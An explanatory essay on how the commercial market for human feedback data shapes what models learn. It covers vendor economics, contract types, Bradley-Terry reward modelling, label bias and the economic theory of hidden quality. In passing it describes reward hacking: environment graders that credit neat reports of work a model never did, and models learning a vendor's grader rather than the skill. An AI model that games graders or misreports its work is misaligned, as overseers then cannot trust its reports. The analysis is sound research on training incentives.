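# How the commercial market for human feedback data shapes what aligned models learn

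## How human feedback is bought and used

Human feedback data records people's judgments about what AI models write, such as which of two answers is better, what a good answer would look like, or whether an answer meets a list of criteria. AI labs train their models on this data and buy much of it from outside vendors, which recruit and manage the raters who make the judgments. The best-known use of the data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that pushes a model towards answers that raters favour. Prices, deadlines and quality checks all affect the raters' work, so they may also affect what the models learn.

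### One preference pair, from instructions to model

A preference pair is a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer a rater preferred. Labs seldom publish their pairs. The *RLHF Book*, a textbook by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes the HelpSteer datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA as the largest recent human preference data released for models. These datasets give an unusually full view of how human feedback is bought and used.

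*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) took prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations and collected answers to each from two of 17 models. NVIDIA instructed raters in writing to put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Raters were normally to ignore length, but in a tie they were to slightly prefer the shorter answer. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the course that goes with the book, in an ordinary purchase the lab and the vendor settle such instructions after signing a contract, and people outside the lab normally never see them.

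NVIDIA got its raters from two vendors, Scale AI for general, scientific and coding prompts, and Translated, a language-services company, for prompts in languages other than English. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Three to five raters independently judged each pair of answers, either choosing one of six grades, from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction, or rejecting both answers. Each rater also wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. Raters could search the web but not consult an AI model.

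For the first HelpSteer dataset, reviewers read samples by hand to supplement automated tests. For this one, Wang and colleagues discarded any pair that even one rater had called invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three scores closest together, discarded the pair if those scores differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them. The released set holds 40,476 pairs.

A commercial lab does much the same under more time pressure. It wants comparisons between answers from its current family of models, because comparisons between other models' answers are less useful for training, so the data can become less useful as its models change. The *RLHF Book* describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches, with much of the early data discarded while the buyer and vendor work out what they mean by a good label.

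With the pairs in hand, the lab trains a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers raters would favour. The usual link between labels and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A ≻ B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, and A ≻ B means that a rater prefers A. The left-hand side is the probability of that preference. The reward r(x, A) is a single number that scores A as an answer to x, and r(x, B) is the score of B. The exponential function exp makes every term positive, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference z between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores 1.39 higher than B, it is 80%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

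*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that comparisons can only determine the differences between answers' scores. Adding ten points to every score would not change the probability that raters prefer one answer to another. A high score therefore means only that raters would probably choose an answer over the alternatives, not that it is correct.

NVIDIA's team used a variant of the formula that gives strong preferences more weight than slight ones, so the choice of vendor may affect what the model learns. Scale AI's raters tended to give clear verdicts, while Translated's hedged more often. Wang and colleagues suspect either that the vendors trained their raters differently or that the multilingual prompts were easier. The coding prompts came from the same collection as the multilingual ones but still received clear verdicts, so the source of the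 prompts is unlikely to fully explain the difference.

In the last step, the model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. No person reads these answers. The reward model's scores replace human ratings, and training can amplify a small bias in those scores.

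The NVIDIA reward models favored longer answers. Wang and colleagues tested their models on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer contains a planted error. The model trained on the English pairs scored the right answer higher 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. The multilingual model's accuracy fell much less, from 84.7% to 78.3%.

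This is consistent with raters following their instructions, which favour the shorter answer in a tie but also reward completeness and useful extra explanation. A conscientious rater may often choose the longer answer for those qualities, and length then becomes a proxy for them. Benchmark scores would not have given NVIDIA a reason to avoid the length-sensitive English reward model. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the starting model scored 62.4. Training with the English reward model raised the score to 87.0, while training with the multilingual one raised it to 69.8.

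### What vendors sell

Besides preference pairs, labs have long bought answers written by people, which the model learns to imitate before RLHF begins. According to the *RLHF Book*, answers generated by strong models have largely replaced human ones, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. Academic studies find that AI-generated preference labels work about as well as human ones, but the leading labs still guard their human preference pairs as a competitive advantage.

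A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or an AI model uses to score an answer. Labs and researchers can combine rubrics with older data. For example, *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) takes 10,000 pairs of answers from a pool that includes the NVIDIA set and has two AI models score both answers in each pair on five dimensions, which yields 100,000 scores. The data still includes the human choice between the answers, but AI models now provide the explanation for it.

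An RL environment is a simulated task with an automatic or rubric-based grader, in which a model learns by trial and error. Some researchers expect environments to partly replace human feedback (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). Mercor, a large vendor whose lawyers, doctors and other specialists rate model answers, bought the environment designer Deeptune in July 2026. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Foody, now presents the company as a supplier of evaluation and training for whole professions and offers businesses the methods it developed for the labs.

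A careless click on a preference pair spoils one record among tens of thousands, whereas a badly chosen rubric criterion or a loophole in an environment's grader affects every graded answer in the same direction.

### Random error and systematic bias

Random label errors are mistakes that favour no particular kind of answer. If 80% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap between them equal to the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or 1.39. If random error then flips 20% of the labels, A wins 68% of comparisons, made up of the 64% where a vote for A survives (0.8 × 0.8) and the 4% where a vote for B flips (0.2 × 0.2). The reward gap shrinks to 0.75.

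A still comes out ahead, because random flips pull every percentage towards 50 but cannot move it past 50 unless they affect more than half the labels. However, the lab needs nearly four times as many labels to establish A's lead with the same confidence. Error on this scale is realistic. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that put the noise in many preference datasets above 20%.

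Systematic label bias means mistakes that consistently favour one kind of answer. Suppose that 30% of raters always pick the longer of two answers without reading closely, while 60% of the remaining, careful raters prefer the shorter one. The shorter answer then wins only 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, of comparisons. Its log-odds of winning fall from 0.41 to −0.32, and the reward model learns the wrong order. Even one such careless rater in six is enough to turn the 60% majority into a tie.

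In the length example, buying more labels only makes the lab more confident in the wrong order. Taking the majority vote of three raters doesn't help either, as the shorter answer's share falls from 42% to 38%. A majority vote does help in the example of random flips, where A's share rises from 68% to 76% because independent mistakes tend to cancel. Raters who always choose the longer answer also agree with one another perfectly, so they seem reliable to anyone who measures quality by the agreement rate (how often raters give the same label).

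Random error in ratings can skew a model much as bias does when it affects some traits more than others. Suppose raters judge layout accurately but guess on facts that take time to check. Their mistakes about facts are random, so the reward for accuracy shrinks, say from 1.39 to 0.75, while the reward for good layout stays at 1.0. An accurate but plain answer used to score higher than a false but well-laid-out one. Now it scores lower, even though no rater favoured falsehood.

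### Biased compared with what?

The discussion so far assumes that there is a right label, but often no label is obviously right, because raters can legitimately want different things from an answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three accounts of the rater's role, each with its own standard for what counts as an error.

In the extension model, raters stand in for the designers and should answer as the designers would, so the designers may overrule any label they disagree with. OpenAI took this view with InstructGPT, its influential RLHF model of 2022. The researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and when hiring raters, they marked down candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

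On the evidence model, raters know something the designers need to find out. This may be a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or a community's view, such as whether a word is offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's early RLHF work under this model because the company mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

Under the authority model, raters have the right to decide because they represent the population, rather like a small legislature. They must therefore be a random or representative sample of that population, and the lab must agree to be bound by their decisions. Commercial rater pools will struggle to meet these conditions. For example, 85% of the raters who worked on NVIDIA's general prompts were in the United States, Britain or Canada.

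Whether the 30% of raters who always choose the longer answer are labelling wrongly depends on what raters are there to do. On the extension model, their labels are wrong if the lab's instructions favour brevity. If raters are there to supply evidence about facts, length is irrelevant, and a label is wrong only where the longer answer is less accurate. On the authority model, if the 30% belong to a representative sample and sincerely like long answers, 42% is the correct tally and there is no bias to remove.

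The right quality checks also depend on the raters' role. NVIDIA threw out pairs on which raters disagreed, which makes sense if the raters are applying the designers' judgment or establishing facts. But if they speak for a population, discarding those pairs removes some of the information the lab paid for.

Coyne recommends choosing the model separately for each trait. Style belongs mostly to extension, since a company has a fair claim to decide its own product's style, while political controversy calls for authority. This seems right, and it gives workable standards for the traits that people most often blame on bought feedback. Length and formatting can be checked against the lab's instructions, and confident falsehoods against the facts. But an instruction to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" does not specify whose idea of harm raters should apply, so some apparent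 noise may come from raters working to different standards. Labs also rarely publish their instructions, so outsiders often have to guess which standard raters were given.

Liu and colleagues assume that a rater who stops paying attention chooses between answers by coin toss, which would make the label errors purely random. (Tossing a coin on 40% of items has the same effect as flipping 20% of labels, since half the tosses come out right anyway.) But picking the longer, tidier or more confident answer is just as quick, and it looks much more like work to a reviewer. When a lab or vendor cuts pay or shortens deadlines, does it mostly get random label error, which it can overcome by buying more labels, or systematic label bias, which it can't?

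## Prices, contracts and customers: what market records show

Financial records can show who profits when raters hurry and who pays when the work is bad. They contain no labels, so they cannot be used to tell whether a hurried rater guesses at random or picks the longer answer. Most vendors are private companies that publish no accounts, so the evidence comes from documents that journalists have seen, a few company filings, research for investors, and interviews.

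### Mercor's accounts

Mercor is the best-documented private vendor. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* draws on the company's financial documents. Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for 2025. About 91% of the first-half revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products run on. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

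Gross revenue counts everything customers pay, including what Mercor passes on to its contractors. 茄子, who summarised the report in Chinese, puts the contractors' share at about two thirds, and Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile for investors, gives a similar 60–70%. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. On these figures, contractors received roughly $410 million in the half-year, and Mercor kept about $200 million for its other costs and profit.

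Mercor's hourly rates fit its margin fairly well. Contrary Research's investor profile of Mercor gives average pay of $85 an hour in October 2025 and a mark-up of about 35% as of early 2024. Adding 35% to $85 makes a bill of about $115, of which Mercor would keep 26%. Elsewhere the profile describes the 35% as Mercor's share of the whole bill, but that would be a higher margin than the company had reached even by mid-2026.

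Mercor forecasts a margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. At a 33% margin, a customer pays $127 for an hour of work for which the worker earns $85. For a 56% margin, the price would have to rise to $193 or the worker's pay fall to $56. Mercor instead expects to raise its margin through growth and a change in its mix of business, and selling the same dataset or piece of software several times would certainly help. Still, a vendor with that target has a lasting reason to look for cheaper labour.

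Annualised revenue, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, is a less reliable figure. Mercor's reached $2 billion in June 2026, and Sacra estimates $3 billion for the end of October. For October 2025, Contrary Research gives $450 million and reports that Mercor was paying contractors over $1.5 million a day. Those payments would come to nearly $550 million a year, more than the reported revenue, so the two figures can't both describe the same business on the same definitions.

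### How other vendors compare

Surge AI was larger than Mercor until recently, and it markets itself on quality. According to Contrary Research, it had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, with 250 staff and no outside investors. Meta paid it $150 million that year, an eighth of its revenue, and its contract with Google grew to more than $100 million a year. Surge charges 1.5 to ten times as much as its competitors, but its margin is not public.

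Contrary Research puts Scale AI's 2024 revenue at $870 million, while Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, put it at more than $1.4 billion. One figure may be revenue for the calendar year and the other an annualised year-end rate, but it is still unclear whether Scale or Surge was the bigger company.

New vendors can grow quickly. Handshake, a recruiting network for students, entered the business in 2025 and reached $1 billion in gross annualised revenue in 2026. A smaller company, micro1, grew from $100 million to $500 million in eight months. Estimates of the whole market have lagged behind this growth. Contrary Research cites one that puts all data labelling in 2026 at $2.6 billion, which is less than Mercor's annualised revenue alone.

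Unlike these companies, Innodata is publicly traded and must disclose its dependence on large customers. Innodata reports in its annual filing that one customer supplied about 58% of its revenue in 2025, up from 48% in 2024. Total revenue rose 48% to $251.7 million, according to Innodata's *48% Full-Year Revenue Growth and Strong Q4 Results*. That customer therefore paid about $146 million in 2025, up from about $82 million in 2024, and accounted for almost four fifths of the company's revenue growth.

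The accounts show little sign that a customer in that position has forced prices down. Innodata (2026) reports that its adjusted gross margin rose to 49% in the second quarter of 2026, while revenue grew 58%. Trader-Zeitung's *Präzisionsdaten für die Robotik! Innodatas Sprung in die physische Intelligenz!* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue grew 53% on the year, to $95.6 million. The adjustments are Innodata's own, so the 49% is not directly comparable with Mercor's 33%, but both margins rose.

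### Types of contract

Vendors and labs mostly keep their contracts secret. Surge works under non-disclosure agreements, and Mercor does not publish its prices. But the main types of contract are fairly clear, and each gives the vendor a different incentive.

| Contract | How the vendor earns more | Who bears the cost of bad work |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly cost plus a margin | Bills more hours, or finds cheaper raters for the same hourly price | The lab, which pays for the bad hours and often for the repairs |
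| Price per item | Delivers more items, with less labour on each | The lab, unless it notices in time to demand a correction |
| Price per accepted item | Gets more items past the lab's check | The vendor for errors the check catches, the lab for the rest |
| Managed project at a fixed fee | Finishes with less labour | The vendor for any rework the contract requires, the lab for flaws it finds later |
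| Commissioned dataset or RL environment | Builds it cheaply and, if the contract allows, sells it again | The vendor until acceptance, then every lab that trains on it |

Mercor mainly charges labs by the hour. Surge charges by the project, and sellers of RL environments often quote a price per task. Nobody has published figures on how often labs pay only for accepted items.

The type of contract can affect how much a vendor gains from careless rating. Suppose a vendor pays a rater $30 an hour and charges the lab $40.50 for the ten comparisons the rater makes in that time. The rater then starts skimming and makes 20 comparisons an hour. If the lab pays by the hour, the vendor still earns $10.50 an hour, and the lab gets twice as many comparisons for its money. If the lab pays $4.05 per comparison, the vendor's profit rises to $51 an hour. Under that contract, the vendor can profit from skimming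 without asking for it, just by being slow to object.

Hourly billing removes this reward for haste, but it gives the vendor no financial reason to prevent padding. The lab also pays for discarded early batches, a cost the vendor might bear if it were paid per accepted item.

Paying vendors only for accepted items is a good remedy for errors that the lab can detect, but it ties the vendor's income to the lab's acceptance check. If the lab accepts a label when other raters agree with it, the vendor's most profitable raters are those who agree with the others most often, including any who always choose the longer answer. Such a contract could therefore reduce random label error while leaving systematic bias unchanged or even increasing it.

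### The price of an RL environment

The best information on environments comes from Barber and Denain's work for the research group Epoch AI. They questioned 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs, half on calls and half in writing. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. One researcher at a newer lab had seen $300,000 to $500,000, and a founder said seven figures or more was common.

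Several interviewees said a single task costs $200 to $2,000. A very complex software task can cost $20,000, but that is rare. At the usual prices, a $300,000–$500,000 contract buys between 150 and 2,500 tasks, far fewer than NVIDIA's 40,476 preference pairs.

The simulated software costs extra. Kourabi and Patel put a copy of an ordinary website at about $20,000, a figure that Barber and Denain repeat from them, and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service, can cost around $300,000. Labs can reuse the copies for later models, but once a model solves a task about 70% of the time, a lab may have to replace that task with a harder one.

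Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. If that premium only replaces lost sales, sellers expect to sell a typical environment to four or five labs. Non-exclusive buyers pay much less, but they share the product's flaws. If the grader gives credit for a neat report of work that the model never did, several competing labs may teach their models to write such reports, and comparing the labs' models would not expose the problem.

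Anthropic seems to have paid for exclusivity more than most. Kourabi and Patel write that it is often the first customer of new environment companies, on exclusive terms. Barber and Denain cite a budget figure of over $1 billion a year for environments, as does Contrary Research. The figure comes from a September 2025 story in The Information, which reported that Anthropic had discussed spending this much, not that it had done so.

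### What vendors guarantee

The leading labs do not publish the guarantees they get, but two vendors' standard terms give an idea of where negotiations start. Sama's *Master Service Agreement* covers image labelling among other services. Appen's *Master Services Agreement* (2021), a template the company supplied to a British government marketplace, covers a wider range of data work. A lab spending $100 million a year can presumably get better terms.

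Under Sama's terms, the customer accepts the work on delivery unless the project order sets out another procedure. Appen allows five business days for review. After that, silence counts as acceptance, and so does making "productive use" of the work.

Sama and Appen both promise to work to generally accepted industry standards. Customers have 30 days to complain to Sama and 90 days to complain to Appen. If the complaint is justified, the vendor must redo the work or, failing that, refund the fee. Neither company promises accurate labels. Sama promises that its workers have the necessary skills but makes "no guarantee regarding the accuracy" of its results. Neither warranty includes a minimum agreement rate, a service level such as a maximum turnaround time, or a right to have a poor rater replaced. A customer that wants any of these has to write them into the project order, which outsiders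 never see.

These terms suit errors that a customer can spot in a sample, but they suit a bias towards long answers very badly. The lab may discover the bias only after training a reward model, and by then it has made productive use of the data. It could still invoke Appen's 90-day warranty, but it would have to argue that the raters fell below industry standards, which they did not if raters everywhere like long answers.

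A refund also covers only a small part of the loss. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it uses in training. If a $200 task is worthless, a full refund returns $200 of the $2,600 the lab has spent. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if labs think cheap tasks waste money, but even if computing cost a quarter as much, the lab would bear most of the loss. Appen's template excludes liability for indirect losses and caps total liability at twelve months' fees.

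The templates also differ on who may reuse the work. Sama gives the customer sole ownership of what it delivers, but may use the same staff to do similar work for a competitor. Appen keeps a broad licence to the work even when it transfers the copyright to the customer. A lab on terms like Appen's would have to negotiate separately for exclusivity.

### Leaving Scale AI

A lab can threaten to leave a vendor to try to get what the contract doesn't guarantee. The best test of that threat came in June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI lab. According to Contrary Research, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts with Scale. Kourabi and Patel say, a little more cautiously, that several labs mostly stopped buying from Scale to keep Meta from getting access to the data they most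 wanted.

The departing labs had other suppliers to turn to, and most of Surge's customers also have contracts with its rivals. Mercor's annualised revenue rose from about $75 million in February 2025 to $450 million in October. Its co-founder Adarsh Hiremath said the company's biggest competitor had been "torpedoed overnight". Some of Mercor's growth would have happened anyway, since it had been growing by 50% a month in 2024.

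Contrary Research describes labs' switching costs as low in its profile of Surge, but argues in its profile of Mercor that a vendor becomes harder to replace as it gradually learns each lab's standards. Both can be true, but the speed with which customers left Scale suggests that a lab that already has a second vendor can manage without the first.

Something similar happened to Mercor in March 2026, when hackers broke in through another supplier's software. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and, according to 茄子, had not resumed it by late July. Dina (2026) treats Meta as a lost customer in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, but Mercor's revenue kept rising.

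In both cases, the labs left because of publicly reported events, a change of ownership and a security breach, rather than bad labels. There is no public example of a leading lab dropping a major vendor because its raters favoured confident or flattering answers. That may be partly because labs keep such decisions quiet, but this kind of bias is also much harder to notice than a change of ownership or a breach.

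Labs have set up their purchasing so that they can drop suppliers. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, probably to make environments a commodity and lower their price. It makes most of these companies build to a common technical framework so that it can manage so many suppliers. OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more overall, and it is building its own human data team. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams do much of the buying.

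A lab with an in-house team avoids paying the vendor's margin, which is up to a third of the bill at Mercor's rate, but has to pay for managing the raters itself. It also keeps its plans private. Hiring a vendor's staff to build the team may not be simple, because Sama's terms, for example, bar either side from recruiting people who worked on a project during the project and for two years afterward, except through general job advertisements.

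Some labs have also taken back the design of the reward. The industry blogger seanzcai writes in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* that by January 2026 many top labs preferred to buy raw records of professional work and build the environments themselves, because newer vendors' environments were so poor. This seems to me the most promising change for anyone worried about bias, because the people who choose what the model gets rewarded for would no longer profit from selling more tasks.

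### Bargaining power over price and quality

Labs should be able to push prices down because there are so few buyers, and in part of the market they probably do. More than 35 companies sell environments, and nearly all of them have fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. A company like that can hardly refuse when a lab asks for a discount on another copy of a website.

Recruiters offer much higher rates for scarce experts. In October 2026, they were offering lawyers up to $400 an hour and specialists in condensed matter physics $170, according to Bloomberg figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Surge's labour platform advertises $25 to $50 an hour for general work, while many of its competitors pay about $5 in poorer countries. Together with the rising margins at Mercor and Innodata, these rates suggest that labs have mostly been competing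 for good raters rather than forcing down suppliers' prices.

That could change if spending slows. In *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear*, Hornstein points to customer concentration as a risk for Mercor. The company is trying to reduce that risk and forecasts that foundation-model companies will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that it also plans to open an office in Asia and seek customers among Chinese developers. If the plan works, each lab will account for a smaller share of Mercor's revenue and will find it harder to dictate terms.

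Labs have plenty of power to demand qualities they can measure, such as difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to solve a new task at least 2–3% of the time, because it learns nothing from a task it always fails. A lab can check this by running its model on the task 64 or 128 times. Checking that a high score means the model really did the work is much slower, and one founder said it took "many many iterations".

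A vendor can meet a difficulty target without making a task any more useful. According to seanzcai, some large vendors build unrealistic benchmarks, sell data for improving on them, and make the tasks harder when models already do well. Researchers often control the budgets but may know little about law or medicine, so they are poorly placed to object. This is one insider's account, and seanzcai also offers to appraise vendors' data for them, but a vendor that both sells training data and runs a benchmark has a clear conflict of interest. Mercor does both. Its benchmark, APEX, covers professional tasks, and Sacra reports that a model trained on nearly 2,000 of Mercor's cases came first on the corporate-law part. The model may well have become better at law, or it may have learned what Mercor's graders look for, and a lab cannot tell which from the vendor's benchmark alone.

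## Economic theory: why a lab cannot easily buy quality

Since about 1970, economists have studied buyers who cannot judge the quality of what they are buying, mostly in the markets for used cars, car repairs and medical care. They have found several ways in which hidden information lowers quality, each requiring a different remedy. Which of these applies to human feedback depends on what each party knows.

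| | Knows | Has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | How much care went into each label, and which shortcuts save time | What the lab wants the label for, and how the model turned out |
| Vendor | Who did the work, what it cost, and how reviewers checked it | How closely a rater read a given item, and what the lab will do with the data |
| Lab | What the data is for, what its model does badly, and how the model turned out | Who did the work, how much care they took, and whose labels changed the model |

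A lab can use its private knowledge of its own model to get more from a dataset than the vendor intended. *Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024) gives the example of a company with a safety classifier, a program that blocks harmful answers before users see them. The classifier wrongly blocks 20 of every 100 safe answers and lets through 40 of every 100 harmful ones, so with equal numbers of each it is right 70% of the time. A vendor offers data that would correct all the missed harmful answers but only 55% of the false alarms. Used as the vendor expects, the data would raise accuracy to 95.5%. But the company can first set its classifier to let everything through. Accuracy drops to 50%, but every mistake is now a missed harmful answer, which the new data corrects. The company gets a perfect classifier from a dataset that the vendor designed and priced for a different customer.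 Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a vendor facing such buyers does best to stop tailoring its data and sell one complete dataset at one price.

The trick works because the company knows exactly which mistakes the data will correct. A lab that buys preference pairs doesn't have that information. If it knew that 30% of its raters always picked the longer answer, it could adjust for that, so much of the harm from a one-sided error comes from the lab not noticing it. Training a model on the labels is a poor way to find such errors because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the model's performance reflects many raters' work at once, is known only later, and is only a noisy sign of any one rater's effort.

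### Lemons and merchants

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows that a market can collapse when buyers know less than sellers about quality. Suppose the quality of used cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every sale could make both better off. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at the same price, p. Only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, which makes the average quality on offer p/2. To a buyer, the average car is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. The same is true at any price, so nobody trades.

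Economists call it adverse selection when good sellers leave a market because buyers cannot recognise them. A vendor that pays for careful reading has higher costs than one that doesn't, but both get the same price if labs can't tell their labels apart. The careful vendor then loses money or stops being careful.

The data market has not collapsed. Vendors' revenues have multiplied, and Surge charges up to ten times as much as its competitors, which it couldn't do if labs saw no differences between vendors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless applies Akerlof's argument to datasets directly, while *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) objects that data is often not a textbook lemons market, because sellers don't know what their data is worth to a particular buyer either. Both are partly right about human feedback. A vendor can't know how much a label will improve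 a model, but it knows whether it paid for ten minutes of reading or two, which is enough for a careless vendor to undercut a careful one.

A vendor could play the role of the merchants in Akerlof's article, who can identify and guarantee good cars and can earn up to the full difference between what a car is worth to its owner and to a buyer. Mercor's third of the bill would be a reasonable reward for telling careful raters from careless ones. If a vendor can't do that, the lab is paying it to recruit average raters. Professional licences, another of Akerlof's remedies, solve only part of the problem. A lawyer's licence is good evidence that a rater could find the error in a contract, but not that the rater looked for one.

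### The verification paradox

Letting buyers inspect used cars would solve most of the problem in that market, but inspection creates a new problem with data. A buyer has to examine data to judge it, and anyone who can examine it can copy it. A lab that has read all 500 rubrics in a collection, for example, no longer needs to buy them. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) calls this the verification paradox.

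Sellers can show samples instead, but a vendor can give the sample to its best raters and the main order to whoever is available. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding test, in which small models are trained on part of the data and the results are used to estimate what the full dataset would do for a large model. If a neutral third party ran the test, the lab would not hold a copy of the data during it. The estimate would still inherit the faults of the benchmark used to evaluate the small models, so labels that favour length would do well on a benchmark that rewards it. Jia and colleagues also leave open whether such estimates hold for complex tasks such as reinforcement learning, where labs use most preference data.

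Labs commission much of their human feedback, so they sign the contract before there is any data to copy or inspect. They have to judge a promise about the work, and they may still be unable to judge the quality of the data when it arrives.

### When quality stays hidden after use

Buyers can judge some goods, like clothes, before purchase, and others, like wine, by using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which buyers have trouble judging even after use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains that economists now use the term in two ways. In the first, a car owner may not know which repair the car needs, but can tell whether it runs afterwards. In the second, a shopper knows she wants organic vegetables, but can't tell by eating them whether she got any.

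Human feedback can be a credence good in both senses. A lab may not know whether a medical prompt needs a cardiologist or just a careful reader. The lab may also misjudge the labels after training, especially if their faults raise the scores it uses to evaluate them. For example, NVIDIA's length-sensitive reward model produced the better result on Arena Hard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats datasets as goods whose quality buyers can judge through use, like wine. This is right for gross faults but too optimistic about a bias that looks like an improvement.

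Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, work out when such a market serves its customers well. In their model, a customer has either a small problem or a big one, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap treatment fixes small problems and an expensive one fixes both. If customers are alike and stay with the seller who makes the diagnosis, the market works under either liability or verifiability. Liability means the seller must supply a treatment that solves the problem. Verifiability means the customer can check which treatment the seller supplied, though not whether it was necessary. With verifiability alone, sellers choose prices that give them the same profit on either treatment, because customers could infer from any other prices which treatment the seller would push.

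Without liability or verifiability, sellers always supply the cheap treatment. Suppose an adequate label is worth $30 to a lab, 30% of prompts need a specialist who costs $20, and a generalist can handle the rest for $2 each. Matching raters to prompts would cost $7.40 on average and leave the lab $22.60 better off per prompt. Competing vendors instead use generalists for everything and charge $2. The lab gets an adequate label 70% of the time, worth $21 on average, and comes out $19 ahead. It may know that many of the labels are bad and still find them worth buying. Trade would stop only if nearly all prompts needed a specialist. At 95%, for example, a generalist's label would be worth $1.50 on average, less than its $2 price. This outcome fits a fast-growing market with patchy quality better than the market collapse in Akerlof's model.

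Liability is weak in this market, judging by Sama's and Appen's standard terms, which do not promise accurate labels. Verification is easier to arrange, since a lab can ask for credentials, time logs or screen recordings. The logs and recordings can show that a cardiologist had the item open for ten minutes, but not whether the cardiologist was paying attention to it.

In this model, percentage mark-ups may also give vendors a reason to recommend specialists for prompts that don't need them. A vendor that adds 35% to wages earns $29.75 on an hour of work at $85 but $8.75 on an hour at $25. Labs could remove this incentive by paying the vendor the same fee per hour whoever does the work.

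### Paying for what the lab can count

Raters choose how much care to take, which is less clear-cut than choosing between two treatments. Moral hazard is the temptation to save effort when the payer cannot observe it, and the usual remedy is to pay for results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that paying for results can backfire when a job has several parts and the payer can measure only some of them.

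In one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, a builder divides time between finishing on schedule, which the homeowner can measure, and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't. The contract pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus and that time spent on either part of the job is equally tiring. Without a bonus, the builder has no reason to prefer either part and will divide the time as the homeowner asks. Any bonus, however small, makes time spent on punctuality more valuable to the builder than time spent on detail, so the builder spends all of it on punctuality. If the house is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract pays no bonus.

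For a rater, the number of finished items is easy to measure and careful reading isn't. The two may not compete as completely as in the builder's case, so Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula for the best rate of pay per unit of measured output:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are what the lab gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured parts. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each kind of effort gets harder as the rater does more of it, and C₁₂ is how quickly it gets harder as the rater does more of the other kind. The term r is how much the rater dislikes risk, and σ₁² is the amount of random error in the measurement.

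If the lab can count items perfectly, σ₁² is zero and the denominator is 1. When B₁ is 1, B₂ is 2 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best piece rate is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so the lab should pay nothing per item even though it values more items and can count every one.

C₁₂ can also be negative, which means that effort on one part makes the other easier. Paying for the measured part then improves both. NVIDIA's written justifications may have worked this way, since a choice is easier to explain after reading both answers. The benefit disappears if raters secretly get an AI model to write the explanation.

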